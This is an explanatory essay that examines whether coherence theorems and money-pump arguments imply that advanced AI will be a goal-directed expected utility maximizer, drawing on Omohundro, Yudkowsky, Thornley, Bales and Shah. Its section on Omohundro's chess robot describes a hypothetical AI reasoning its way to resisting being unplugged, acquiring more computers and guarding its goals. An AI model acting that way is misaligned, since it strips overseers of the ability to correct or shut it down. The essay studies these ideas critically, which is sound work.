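# Do coherence arguments for goal-directed AI hold when an agent cannot foresee every possibility?

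## Preferences, expected utility and sure loss

A coherence argument is an argument that an agent must be an expected utility maximizer or else be open to sure loss. An expected utility maximizer chooses as if picking the option with the highest probability-weighted utility, where utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. Economists and philosophers developed these arguments in the twentieth century as part of the theory of rational choice. Writers on AI safety later used them to predict that a sufficiently capable AI system's choices will come to look like those of an expected utility maximizer, because the system will not waste what it values. They expect such a system to be goal-directed, meaning it will consistently choose whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

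The theorems behind the prediction assume an agent that can list in advance everything relevant that might happen, everything it could do and everything that could result, which real agents often cannot do. The prediction also involves three separate claims, namely that rationality requires maximizing expected utility, that advanced AI will conform to this requirement, and that conforming makes an AI goal-directed. One can accept the first without the second, or the second without the third. All three draw on decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, preferences and choices should fit together.

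### Preferences and lotteries

Decision theory starts from comparisons between options, where A ≿ B means that an agent finds A at least as desirable as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≿ B holds and B ≿ A does not. It is indifferent between them, written A ∼ B, when A ≿ B and B ≿ A both hold. If neither holds, the agent has a preferential gap, which the classical theory rules out.

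A ranking alone doesn't show how strongly an agent prefers one option to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The traveller might think Bangkok almost as good as Cardiff, or barely better than Amsterdam. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used lotteries to distinguish these cases. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The traveller chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, then setting u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1 gives u(Bangkok) = 0.75.

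The expected utility of a lottery L, with outcomes O₁ to Oₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, is the sum of the utilities weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

An 80% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam therefore has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. This is higher than Bangkok's 0.75, so an expected utility maximizer takes the lottery. If the chance of Cardiff is 60%, the lottery's expected utility falls to 0.6 and the agent chooses Bangkok. The scale is arbitrary. Utilities of 1, 4 and 5 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff produce the same choices, because multiplying every utility by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, never changes which option has the highest expected utility.

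### The four axioms

The calculation assumes that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this from four axioms, which are conditions on preferences. In the table, pA + (1−p)C stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The capital letters may stand for outcomes or for further lotteries.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
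|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. | A ≿ B or B ≿ A |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of some third option does not reverse their order. | If A ≿ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≿ pB + (1−p)C, for any C and any p from 0 to 1 |
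| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then pA + (1−p)C ∼ B for some p from 0 to 1 |

Each axiom has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges completeness by raising the question of whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers answer that rationality governs the judgements an agent makes but does not require it to judge every case. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey and require only that one could fill in the missing preferences without violating the other axioms.

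Continuity implies that some small enough risk of death is worth taking for ten dollars. Many people reject this when they hear it stated that way, but they take such a risk when they cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. In one version, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500. Many take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the 33% chance of $2,500 in the second. The two choices differ only in 66% of cases, where both options pay $2,400 in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence requires the agent to ignore whatever the options share. No assignment of utilities fits both preferences, because the first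 requires 0.34u($2,400) to exceed 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0) and the second requires the opposite. Some theorists conclude that people are irrational here, others that independence is too strong. A third group redescribes the outcomes, so that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 counts as worse than just winning nothing.

### What a representation theorem shows

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes. Such preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. Such results are called representation theorems because they show that a certain mathematical description fits the agent's preferences.

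An agent can fit the theorem's description without storing a utility function or multiplying anything by a probability. A machine that looked up every choice in a stored list would fit it, provided the entries respected the axioms. Other descriptions would also fit, since an agent that ranked lotteries by the cube of their expected utility would make exactly the same choices. Thoma concludes in *Decision Theory* that the theorems alone give no reason to identify the utilities and probabilities in the representation with the agent's actual desires and beliefs.

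How much this matters depends on what one takes utility to be. For the theorists whom Thoma calls constructivists, utility is only a convenient summary of preferences. Realists take it to measure the strength of real desires, so they need another argument to connect the representation with the agent's psychology. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, go further and deny that representation theorems can either define an agent's beliefs and utilities or justify the rule of maximizing expected utility. When predicting how an AI will behave, it is safer to assume only that the theorem describes a pattern in preferences. Claims about the mechanism that produces the pattern need separate evidence.

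### Savage's acts, states and outcomes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with their probabilities attached, as in a raffle with a known number of tickets. Most decisions do not. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage replaced lotteries with a framework of states, outcomes and acts. States are ways the world might be that lie outside the agent's control. Outcomes are the things the agent ultimately cares about, and an act assigns one outcome to each state. Here is the choice of whether to take an umbrella on a walk, with two acts and three states:

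| | No rain | Drizzle | Downpour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | very comfortable walk | damp walk | miserable wet walk |
| Take the umbrella | comfortable walk | comfortable walk | comfortable walk |

An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes in each state, each weighted by that state's probability. Savage's theorem derives these probabilities from the agent's preferences. For example, if the walker would rather stake a prize on a downpour than stake the same prize on drizzle, the walker evidently thinks a downpour more likely. Savage proved that if preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, they fix a single probability function over states and, up to the choice of scale, a utility function over outcomes. The axioms again include completeness and transitivity, along with the sure-thing principle, a relative of independence that requires the agent,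 when comparing two acts, to ignore any state in which they have the same outcome.

This strong result requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. The table contains four distinct outcomes and three states, so the walker must rank 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 acts but can perform only two of them. One of the other 62 yields a miserable wet walk in every state, including the one without rain. Thoma gives a more extreme example, an act that brings its agent great happiness even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow. The full theorem also needs far more than three states, because one axiom requires the agent to be able to divide the possibilities into events of ever smaller probability, for instance by imagining more coin tosses. Savage intended his theory for small worlds, which are decision problems whose relevant states, options and outcomes the agent can list in advance.

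An observer who sees only what an agent actually does has much less information. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) notes that without further assumptions, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world.

### A money pump

These theorems establish what follows if an agent satisfies the axioms, but they don't mention loss or give an agent that violates the axioms a reason to care. The usual reason is that violations can lead the agent into a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Paying for something the agent could have kept for free is dominated in this sense, but losing an ordinary gamble doesn't count, since the agent might have won.

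A money pump is a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates it with an academic choosing among three contracts in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank is worth a small cut in pay. But C pays so much more than A that the academic prefers C to A. These preferences form a cycle, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and so violate transitivity.

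The academic starts with contract A, and a corrupt dean charges a fee for every trade. The fee is $20 in Gustafsson's story, but we can use $1 here. The academic pays a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. Each trade is an improvement by the academic's own preferences. Yet the academic ends up back with contract A, three dollars poorer than if they had refused every offer, and the dean can then offer the same trades again.

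The story assumes that each preference is strong enough to be worth a dollar, but a smaller fee would do, and Gustafsson argues that a strict preference must be worth some payment, however small. A more serious weakness is that the academic never looks ahead. If the academic knew all three offers in advance, they could reason backwards from the last. They would pay to trade B for A, so accepting the second trade means ending up back with A and three dollars poorer. Keeping C is better, so the academic makes only the first trade, paying one dollar for a contract they prefer to A, and has not followed a dominated strategy.

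To exploit an agent with foresight, Gustafsson has the dean ask for payment first. The academic again holds A. The dean offers to end the matter for a dollar, leaving the academic with A. If the academic refuses, the dean offers a free swap of A for B, and if the academic refuses that too, a free swap of A for C. The academic reasons backward from the last offer, where it would take C, which it prefers to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to C, so the academic would take B, which it prefers to C. Refusing the first offer would therefore lead to B. If the academic's preference for A over B is worth more than a dollar, it pays the dollar to keep A, even though it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

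This version depends on the academic knowing the whole sequence of offers from the start. Gustafsson requires this of any good money-pump argument, because losing to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality. The argument does not depend on corrupt deans being common, because it concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational in themselves, not that they lose people money in practice. Gustafsson defends completeness, transitivity and independence with money pumps, but finds only an argument close to a money pump for continuity.

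The academic might also insist that a contract regained after three trades is a different thing from the same contract at the start, in which case the preferences never formed a cycle. Thoma reports the standard worry that if such redescription is always available, transitivity rules out nothing. Gustafsson blocks the redescription with a rule that two outcomes count as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. The rule works, but the money pump argument then depends on a prior judgement about which differences an agent may reasonably care about.

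### A Dutch book

Sure-loss arguments also apply to beliefs. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair according to the agent's credences, that together lose money whatever happens. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.5 that it will rain today and 0.6 that it will not. These credences sum to 1.1, but probability theory requires them to sum to 1. They imply that 50 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it does not. Someone who buys both bets pays $1.10 and collects $1 whether or not it rains, losing 10 cents. If the credences summed to less than 1, a bookmaker could guarantee the agent a loss by buying the bets from the agent instead of selling them.

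The same method works against any betting prices that violate the probability axioms. Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no set of bets guarantees a loss to someone whose prices obey the axioms. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, stresses that the argument needs both results. If people who obeyed the axioms were also open to sure loss, the threat of it would be no reason to obey them.

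An agent with incoherent credences may never lose money, because it can decline to bet or never meet a bookmaker. Hájek adds that the value of two bets together need not be the sum of their separate values, as when neither prize alone covers a bus fare but both together do. These objections count against reading the argument as a prediction that the agent will lose money. They are weaker against another reading, in which the loss is a symptom of inconsistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces this reading to Ramsey and de Finetti. In the rain example, the two bets together guarantee a dollar, but the agent's credences imply a price of $1.10 for them.

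A Dutch book of this kind constrains credences, not preferences among outcomes, so avoiding one does not by itself make an agent an expected utility maximizer. As Hájek points out, the argument also assumes a set of propositions to which the agent assigns credences. In this example, the set already included both rain and no rain before the betting began.

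## The argument from coherence to a goal-directed AI

Philosophers use money pumps and Dutch books to argue about what rationality requires. Writers on AI safety use them to predict what advanced AI systems will do, which takes further premises. Laid out in steps, the prediction is:

1. An agent that is not an expected utility maximizer is open to dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will avoid dominated strategies.
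3. So sufficiently advanced AI will be an expected utility maximizer.
4. Expected utility maximizers are goal-directed, and so tend to seek resources and resist shutdown.

Step 3 follows from the first two, so a critic has to reject step 1, 2 or 4. Grace (2021) reconstructs the argument in similar steps in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, but defends the weaker conclusion that coherence arguments imply some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

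### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro seems to have been the first to argue this way, in 2007, about AI systems that can rewrite their own software. Economists had derived expected utility from axioms, but there is no obvious reason why a machine that has rewritten itself many times would satisfy those axioms. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, therefore asked what a machine would lose by violating them. Everything a machine does takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). Omohundro says a system has a vulnerability if it uses up these resources with no benefit by its own standards. For example, an agent with cyclic preferences among San Francisco, Berkeley and Palo Alto will waste fuel driving in circles even if nobody is trying to exploit it. Omohundro's theorem is that an agent with no vulnerabilities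 must behave as an expected utility maximizer.

Omohundro contrasts machines with evolution to explain why they should be expected to remove their vulnerabilities. Omohundro once watched a bird mistake its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and fly at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Natural selection would have removed this habit only if the species had evolved among shiny bumpers. A self-improving system need not wait for losses, because Omohundro expects it to consider all possibilities in advance and repair any vulnerability it finds. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, adds that the repair must not take too many resources.

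Omohundro (2007) argues in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* that four drives result: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. The standard illustration is a chess robot whose utility is the number of games it wins. Suppose it expects to win 10,000 more games if it keeps running and none if its owner unplugs it. If resisting has a one in ten chance of success, its expected utility is 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000, compared with 0 for giving in. The robot therefore has a reason to resist even if it does not fear death and nobody programmed self-preservation into it. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, because they would let it play more games. It has a reason to protect its utility function too, because a future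 version with a different goal would win fewer games.

This version, however, assumes that the system already has a goal. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Avoiding vulnerabilities makes such a system pursue its goal more consistently, but the argument does not show that a system without a goal would acquire one.

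### Yudkowsky on dominated strategies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI safety, developed the first two premises. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2019) supports premise 1 with a series of examples. In one, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, three fewer apples than she started with. She gave up four apples for each orange she received, then traded oranges away for two and three apples, so no single exchange rate fits her choices.

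A hospital administrator who cares only about the number of lives saved faces the same constraint. If the administrator buys a $1 million liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, the same money could save more people. Once no change in spending could save more people for the same money, the administrator's choices fit some consistent price per life, such as $500,000, even if the administrator never thought of one. This holds at least for options that are small compared with the budget. But the example starts with someone who already wants to save lives and has a list of ways to do it, with known costs and effects.

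For choices under risk, Yudkowsky adapts Allais's paradox. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. Many also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a coin toss in front, where heads pays nothing. Suppose someone with both preferences starts with a switch set to the $1 million gamble. Before the toss, they pay a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, they face the first pair and pay another penny to move the switch back. They would have been better off leaving the switch alone, whichever way the coin landed.

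Like the academic who accepts one trade at a time, this person does not look ahead. Someone who knew about both offers could foresee paying to undo the first move, and would keep the first penny. Exploiting an agent with foresight would therefore take a more elaborate sequence of offers. In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes these examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, rather than as proofs. His essay names Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility.

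*Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, which Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital in 2015, gives the fullest defence of Premise 2. It argues that an AI can become more coherent even if neither it nor its developers care about decision theory. If an AI pays for circular taxi rides, a programmer who sees this will want to stop it, a training process that rewards good results will tend to reward other behaviour, and an AI that can modify itself may notice the wasted money. Each of these processes removes a particular loss and makes the AI more coherent as a side effect.

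Arbital's claim is weaker than premise 2. Perfect coherence would take too much computation, so Arbital predicts only that humans will be unable to foresee any large violation. If a violation is easy enough for humans to spot, the AI can also spot it, and if it is harmful enough to matter, the AI will fix it. Yudkowsky allows for exceptions, such as violations that do no damage, or a powerful system that people build by running known algorithms on huge amounts of hardware and then prevent from modifying itself. He adds that a safe method of developing AI should not depend on advanced AI being coherent.

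### Whether any theorem supports premise 1

Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems" to support premise 1. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems usually cited and concluded that none of them establishes the premise.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing for premise 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms. | Any mention of dominated strategies |
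| Savage | Preferences over acts that satisfy Savage's axioms fit expected utility, with probabilities derived from the preferences. | Any mention of dominated strategies |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | A similar result holds for preferences over propositions. | Any mention of dominated strategies |
| Dutch book | An agent is open to a set of bets with a guaranteed loss if and only if its credences violate the probability axioms. | Any constraint on preferences among outcomes |
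| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms have the same structure as probabilities. | Any constraint on preferences, and any mention of loss |
| Complete class | Given complete and transitive preferences, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero. | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive |

The complete class theorem comes closest. A policy here is a rule for choosing actions in light of observations. Suppose one policy scores 5 in wet weather and 0 in dry, a second scores 0 in wet weather and 5 in dry, and a third scores 2 in both. Tossing a coin between the first two gives an average of 2.5 in either kind of weather, so the third is dominated. The third also fails to maximize expected utility on any forecast, because whatever the chance of rain, one of the other two has an expected score of at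 least 2.5. The example uses numerical scores, and any two numbers can be compared, so it assumes completeness before the theorem is applied.

Thornley finds a similar missing step in Omohundro's own derivation. Omohundro rules out cycles of strict preference and treats this as enough for a full ranking. But an agent might prefer a holiday plus a dollar to the same holiday alone, and have a preferential gap between each of these and a new piano. These preferences contain no cycle, yet no utility function represents them, because the piano would need the same utility as two options with different utilities.

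Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Thornley with a small theorem. Suppose an agent puts a price on every move from one possible world to another, and no round trip costs it money overall. If it would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, then it must demand payment to go from 3 back to 1, since otherwise the round trip would leave it poorer. Ruling out money pumps therefore does imply something about the agent's preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that its conclusion is much weaker than expected utility maximization. Shah acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about whether writers who don't state this assumption have made a serious mistake or just simplified.

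Premise 1 must therefore rest on separate money-pump arguments for the axioms, which require substantive assumptions of their own. Completeness matters most among the axioms because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three assume it. Gustafsson also offers a money pump for completeness, but Thornley replies that an agent can escape it by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

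Adam Bales, another philosopher, examined the whole argument in 2023 and found that premise 1 fails most clearly for continuity. An agent violates continuity if, for example, it prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers B to any gamble between A and C, however unlikely C is. Let A− be A minus a penny, and suppose the agent still prefers A− to B. Then it also prefers A− to every such gamble, so it will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, a 0.1% risk, or any smaller risk. The agent does not lose for certain, because the penny buys a reduction in risk, though the trade may look foolish. An AI that regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad might accept such a trade.

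Continuity looks like the easiest axiom to give up. Bales notes that mathematicians have models of choice without it, and that one could also keep it as a simplifying assumption. Completeness is harder to set aside, and Bales and Thornley disagree about it. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model an AI's behaviour, but does not argue this in detail.

### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

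Even if every violation of the axioms exposed an agent to loss, an advanced AI might tolerate the exposure. Bales points out that successful organizations do. Suppose a company's board has three members who rank three plans as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Each board member's ranking is transitive. But a majority prefers X to Y, a majority prefers Y to Z and a majority prefers Z to X, so the board has cyclic preferences. Many companies still decide by majority vote despite heavy competitive pressure. Presumably money pumps rarely threaten them, or voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

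Bales weighs the benefits of immunity to money pumps against its drawbacks in the same way for AI. Immunity to a trade that nobody will offer has no benefit. To run a money pump, an adversary has to know the AI's preferences and control something the AI wants. Such an adversary could often use fraud, superior information or force instead, and these work against expected utility maximizers too. Bales allows that an adversary with access to an AI's source code might find money pumps easier to run, which would make immunity more valuable.

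But satisfying the axioms takes effort that could have gone into something else, such as understanding financial markets better. Acting exactly as an expected utility maximizer is also computationally intractable when the agent distinguishes many possible states of the world. The agent can use a coarser description, but then it misses detail that may matter.

The third problem arises when an AI designs its own successor. Suppose the AI has the cyclic preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. A transitive successor must lack at least one of these preferences, and it might prefer A to C. It would then pay to get A instead of C, which its designer would regard as worse than useless because it prefers C to A. This undercuts Omohundro's expectation that a self-improving system will always want to remove its cycles. The system has a reason to stop wasting resources on a cycle, but every way of removing the cycle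 means giving up at least one of its current preferences.

Bales concludes that the disadvantages of full immunity probably outweigh the benefits. A weaker version of premise 2 survives, on which development pushes AI towards approximate expected utility maximization, especially in situations that the AI often meets or where exploitation is a real danger. This is close to Arbital's original claim. It supports a prediction about familiar kinds of choice but leaves open how the AI will behave in unfamiliar ones.

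### A utility function for a twitching robot

Suppose that an advanced AI does turn out to be an expected utility maximizer. In 2018 Shah argued that this would tell us nothing about whether it is goal-directed, because some utility function fits any behaviour at all. Let h be everything that has happened to the agent so far, and let a be an action. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

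Whatever the agent does, it scores 1 at every step, and no other way of acting can score higher. Shah's example is a robot that twitches at random because its motors are connected to a random number generator. Over 100 steps it scores 100, and a robot that departs once from that sequence of twitches scores 99. The scoring can be refined to give zero for every step after the first departure, because a single departure might otherwise let the robot run for longer and collect more points.

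This robot does not seek resources or resist shutdown. If it breaks down at step 50, a utility function that scores that outcome highest still describes it. A robot that was trying to twitch as many times as possible, however, would have a reason to guard its power supply. Both robots are expected utility maximizers, but only the second is goal-directed.

A money pump can be explained away in the same way, much as the academic could call a regained contract a different thing. Bales notes that if an agent pays to trade in circles, an observer can attribute to it preferences that depend on the time, and those preferences need not be cyclic. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, and adds that the arguments apply only to agents whose own choices might frustrate their preferences.

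Shah supports the point by imagining an AI that can predict everything perfectly. Without uncertainty, the axioms about lotteries don't matter, and little remains except the requirement that the AI rank outcomes consistently. It would be strange if consistent ranking alone made an AI dangerous, since the danger depends on which outcomes the AI ranks highest.

Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on AI alignment, agrees with Shah that the theorems do not imply goal-directedness but thinks the objection misses Yudkowsky's point. Kosoy reads the argument as a conditional claim that if an agent is goal-directed, then expected utility is the right mathematical model for it. In Kosoy's view, researchers should study goal-directed agents because they are the main source of danger and the most direct way of defending against it. This reading makes the argument more plausible, but goal-directedness becomes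 an assumption, as it was for Omohundro, and premise 4 no longer follows from coherence.

The researcher Wei Dai instead tried to repair the argument by limiting what counts as an outcome. Dai groups together all histories that differ only in ways unlikely to matter to any person, training process or other optimizer. Two random patterns of twitching then count as the same outcome, so no utility function over outcomes can favour one over the other, and the trivial construction fails. Richard Ngo, who had defended Shah's objection, answered that the repair relies on facts about which goals to expect in AI systems, and that a coherence argument adds little once those facts are known.

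Ngo also doubts that there is a neutral way to define outcomes. If outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment, the theory excludes some reasonable aims. For example, someone might want at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years, and a single snapshot may not show whether this happened. If outcomes are whole histories, every sequence of actions is coherent again.

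Other defenders suggest that the behaviour of highly capable agents may have simple explanations in terms of goals. "Win as many chess games as possible" is a short description, whereas the utility function that fits the twitching robot has to encode every twitch. This suggestion would exclude Shah's construction, but it is an empirical claim about AI, and one of its defenders conceded that the usual coherence arguments do not support it. Another reply is that training which grades an AI by its results would eliminate a strange preference for running in circles. That may well be right, but the goal would then come from the training method, not from coherence.

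Bales similarly concludes that expected utility becomes informative only once we know something about the utility functions AI systems are likely to have. A function that gives one point for every chess game won, at any time or place and without limit, would plausibly lead to Omohundro's drives. Mathematical results about these drives also depend on assumptions about what the agent values. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved that an agent will use up the resources in a region it doesn't care about if doing so lets it achieve strictly more elsewhere. The twitching robot does not meet this condition. Alex Turner assigned rewards at random and showed that for most assignments, a sufficiently farsighted optimal agent tends to keep more options open. But developers do not choose rewards at random, so the result may not apply to the systems they build.

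### What the agent has to know in advance

Most of the debate over these premises concerns agents that are already aware of the relevant possibilities. For premise 1, the representation theorems require preferences over every lottery or act that can be constructed from a given set of outcomes. The complete class theorem compares policies across a fixed list of circumstances. A policy that is dominated on that list may still be better in a circumstance the list leaves out.

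Money pump arguments also assume, as Gustafsson requires, that the agent knows what trades it will be offered. Without this knowledge, even an expected utility maximizer can lose money it could have kept. For example, it might pay a dollar for a swap, unaware that the same swap will be free a minute later. It ends up a dollar poorer than it could have been, though its preferences satisfy every axiom.

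Premise 2 requires someone or something to notice that a better alternative exists. Omohundro explicitly assumes this when he contrasts the bird with a self-improving system that considers all possibilities. Yudkowsky concedes that considering them all usually takes too much computation, and relies on the AI to find whatever humans could find. But an agent with plenty of computing power may still fail to consider an option because the option is not in its model of the problem.

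One of Arbital's examples shows how revising probabilities after thinking of a new possibility differs from ordinary incoherence. An agent gives a mathematical claim A a low probability. Later it thinks of a lemma B that would help prove A, and it gives "A and B" a higher probability than it had given A alone. Under probability theory, "A and B" cannot be more probable than A, but the agent never holds both judgements at once. Its probabilities changed because it thought of B, without any outside evidence. Yudkowsky uses the example to illustrate limited computation, but it also shows what can happen when an agent's list of possibilities grows.

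Premise 4 requires the agent's options to include a way to gain resources or avoid shutdown. Omohundro's robot must understand that its owner can unplug it and that it could do something about this. A chess program that chooses only among legal moves has no such option, even if it would benefit from one. But a designer cannot rely on this restriction to prevent the program from gaining resources. One commenter on Shah's argument imagined a chess program whose wide searches exhaust a computer's memory, so the operating system shuts down other programs to free some up. The chess program then has more memory and plays better, and training reinforces the wide searches. It would gain resources without representing the other programs, and so without choosing to gain them as a means to winning.

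## Small worlds, large worlds and unawareness

Savage's theorem requires an agent to rank every possible act, but in the book that introduced the theorem, Savage said he did not believe anyone could do this for most real decisions.

### Savage's two proverbs

Leonard Savage summed up this approach, in which an agent settles in advance what it will do in every situation that might arise, with the proverb "Look before you leap". He summed up the opposing approach, in which the agent leaves some choices until later, with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". He thought there was some truth in both proverbs. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*, his son Sam Savage (2020) quotes his admission that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan a picnic or play a game of chess by the first proverb.

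The rules of chess determine every position that could arise, so a player lacks only the time to examine them all. No such rules determine what could happen at a picnic, so someone with unlimited time to plan one may still overlook some possibilities, such as wasps.

Savage's remedy was to build a small world from a larger one by ignoring detail. *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds* (Drechsler 2012) explains his test for whether such a simplification is acceptable, which compares it with a "grand world" that leaves out no detail. Suppose that in the grand world a windy downpour has a probability of 0.1 and a calm one 0.2. The choices of someone who distinguishes only between downpour, drizzle and no rain should then imply a probability of 0.3 for a downpour, but Savage realized that they might imply a different number. Only someone who already has the grand world can run the test, so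 it doesn't help a real agent judge whether its small world is good enough.

In *Making decisions in large worlds*, the economist Ken Binmore stresses that Savage called it "ridiculous" and "preposterous" to treat every world as small. Many later Bayesians do so anyway. They hold that in any decision, a rational agent gives each possibility a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Binmore compares this to assuming that the earth is flat. The angles of a small triangle on the ground add up to almost exactly 180 degrees, but those of a triangle covering a large part of the globe add up to more.

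Binmore explains Savage's caution by noting that the axioms require an agent's choices to be consistent with one another, but don't require its beliefs to be accurate. Physicists use both quantum theory and relativity, even though the two conflict where they overlap, because each makes accurate predictions in its own domain. So consistency needs a justification. On Binmore's reading, Savage valued it as a check on gut feelings. The agent imagines every course that events might take, asks what it would believe after each, and revises its answers until they are consistent. Savage did something similar after Allais pointed out that Savage's own answers to the Allais paradox were inconsistent.

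The agent has a prior, meaning a set of credences to update when evidence arrives, only at the end of this process. Later Bayesians start with the prior and skip the process that was supposed to justify it. If something happens that the agent never considered, it may do better to rethink its credences than to update them by Bayes' rule.

Small-world models are still useful. Sam Savage points out that paper aeroplanes teach us something true about flight, and Binmore would keep the theory as a modelling tool. But premise 1 of the coherence argument, that an agent must maximize expected utility or be liable to follow dominated strategies, applies to agents in general. Its defenders can justify consistency by money pumps instead of Leonard Savage's check on gut feelings, but a good money pump also works only if the agent knows the trades in advance.

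### Four kinds of uncertainty

Only some kinds of uncertainty make a world large. Drechsler distinguishes several kinds of uncertainty, and the earlier choice of whether to take an umbrella on a walk can illustrate them. Suppose a very comfortable walk has a utility of 10, a comfortable one 8, a damp one 5 and a miserable one 0.

Under risk, the walker knows the probabilities, say 60% for no rain, 10% for drizzle and 30% for a downpour. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 6.5. Taking it guarantees a utility of 8, so the walker takes it.

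Under ambiguity, the walker cannot settle on one set of probabilities. Perhaps drizzle still has a 10% chance, but forecasts of a downpour range from 0 to 30%. The expected utility of leaving the umbrella then ranges from 6.5 to 9.5. Taking it is still worth 8, so expected utility alone doesn't determine the choice.

Option uncertainty means not knowing what an act will lead to in a given state. For example, a downpour might turn the umbrella inside out, so taking it could lead to a comfortable walk or a miserable one. Savage handled such cases by splitting the state in two, here into a downpour in which the umbrella holds and one in which it fails. With the original probabilities, the walker should then leave the umbrella at home if it would fail in more than 62.5% of downpours. But the walker may have no idea how often umbrellas fail, and then the option uncertainty has become ambiguity.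 Savage's theorem also requires the walker to rank 256 acts after the split, up from 64. Drechsler concludes that such moves shift uncertainty from one part of the problem to another without removing it.

State space uncertainty means the list of states may be incomplete. Suppose the walker has not thought of hail, which would tear the umbrella and bruise the walker. The table then has no column for hail and no utility for a bruising walk, so the walker cannot assign hail even a vague probability.

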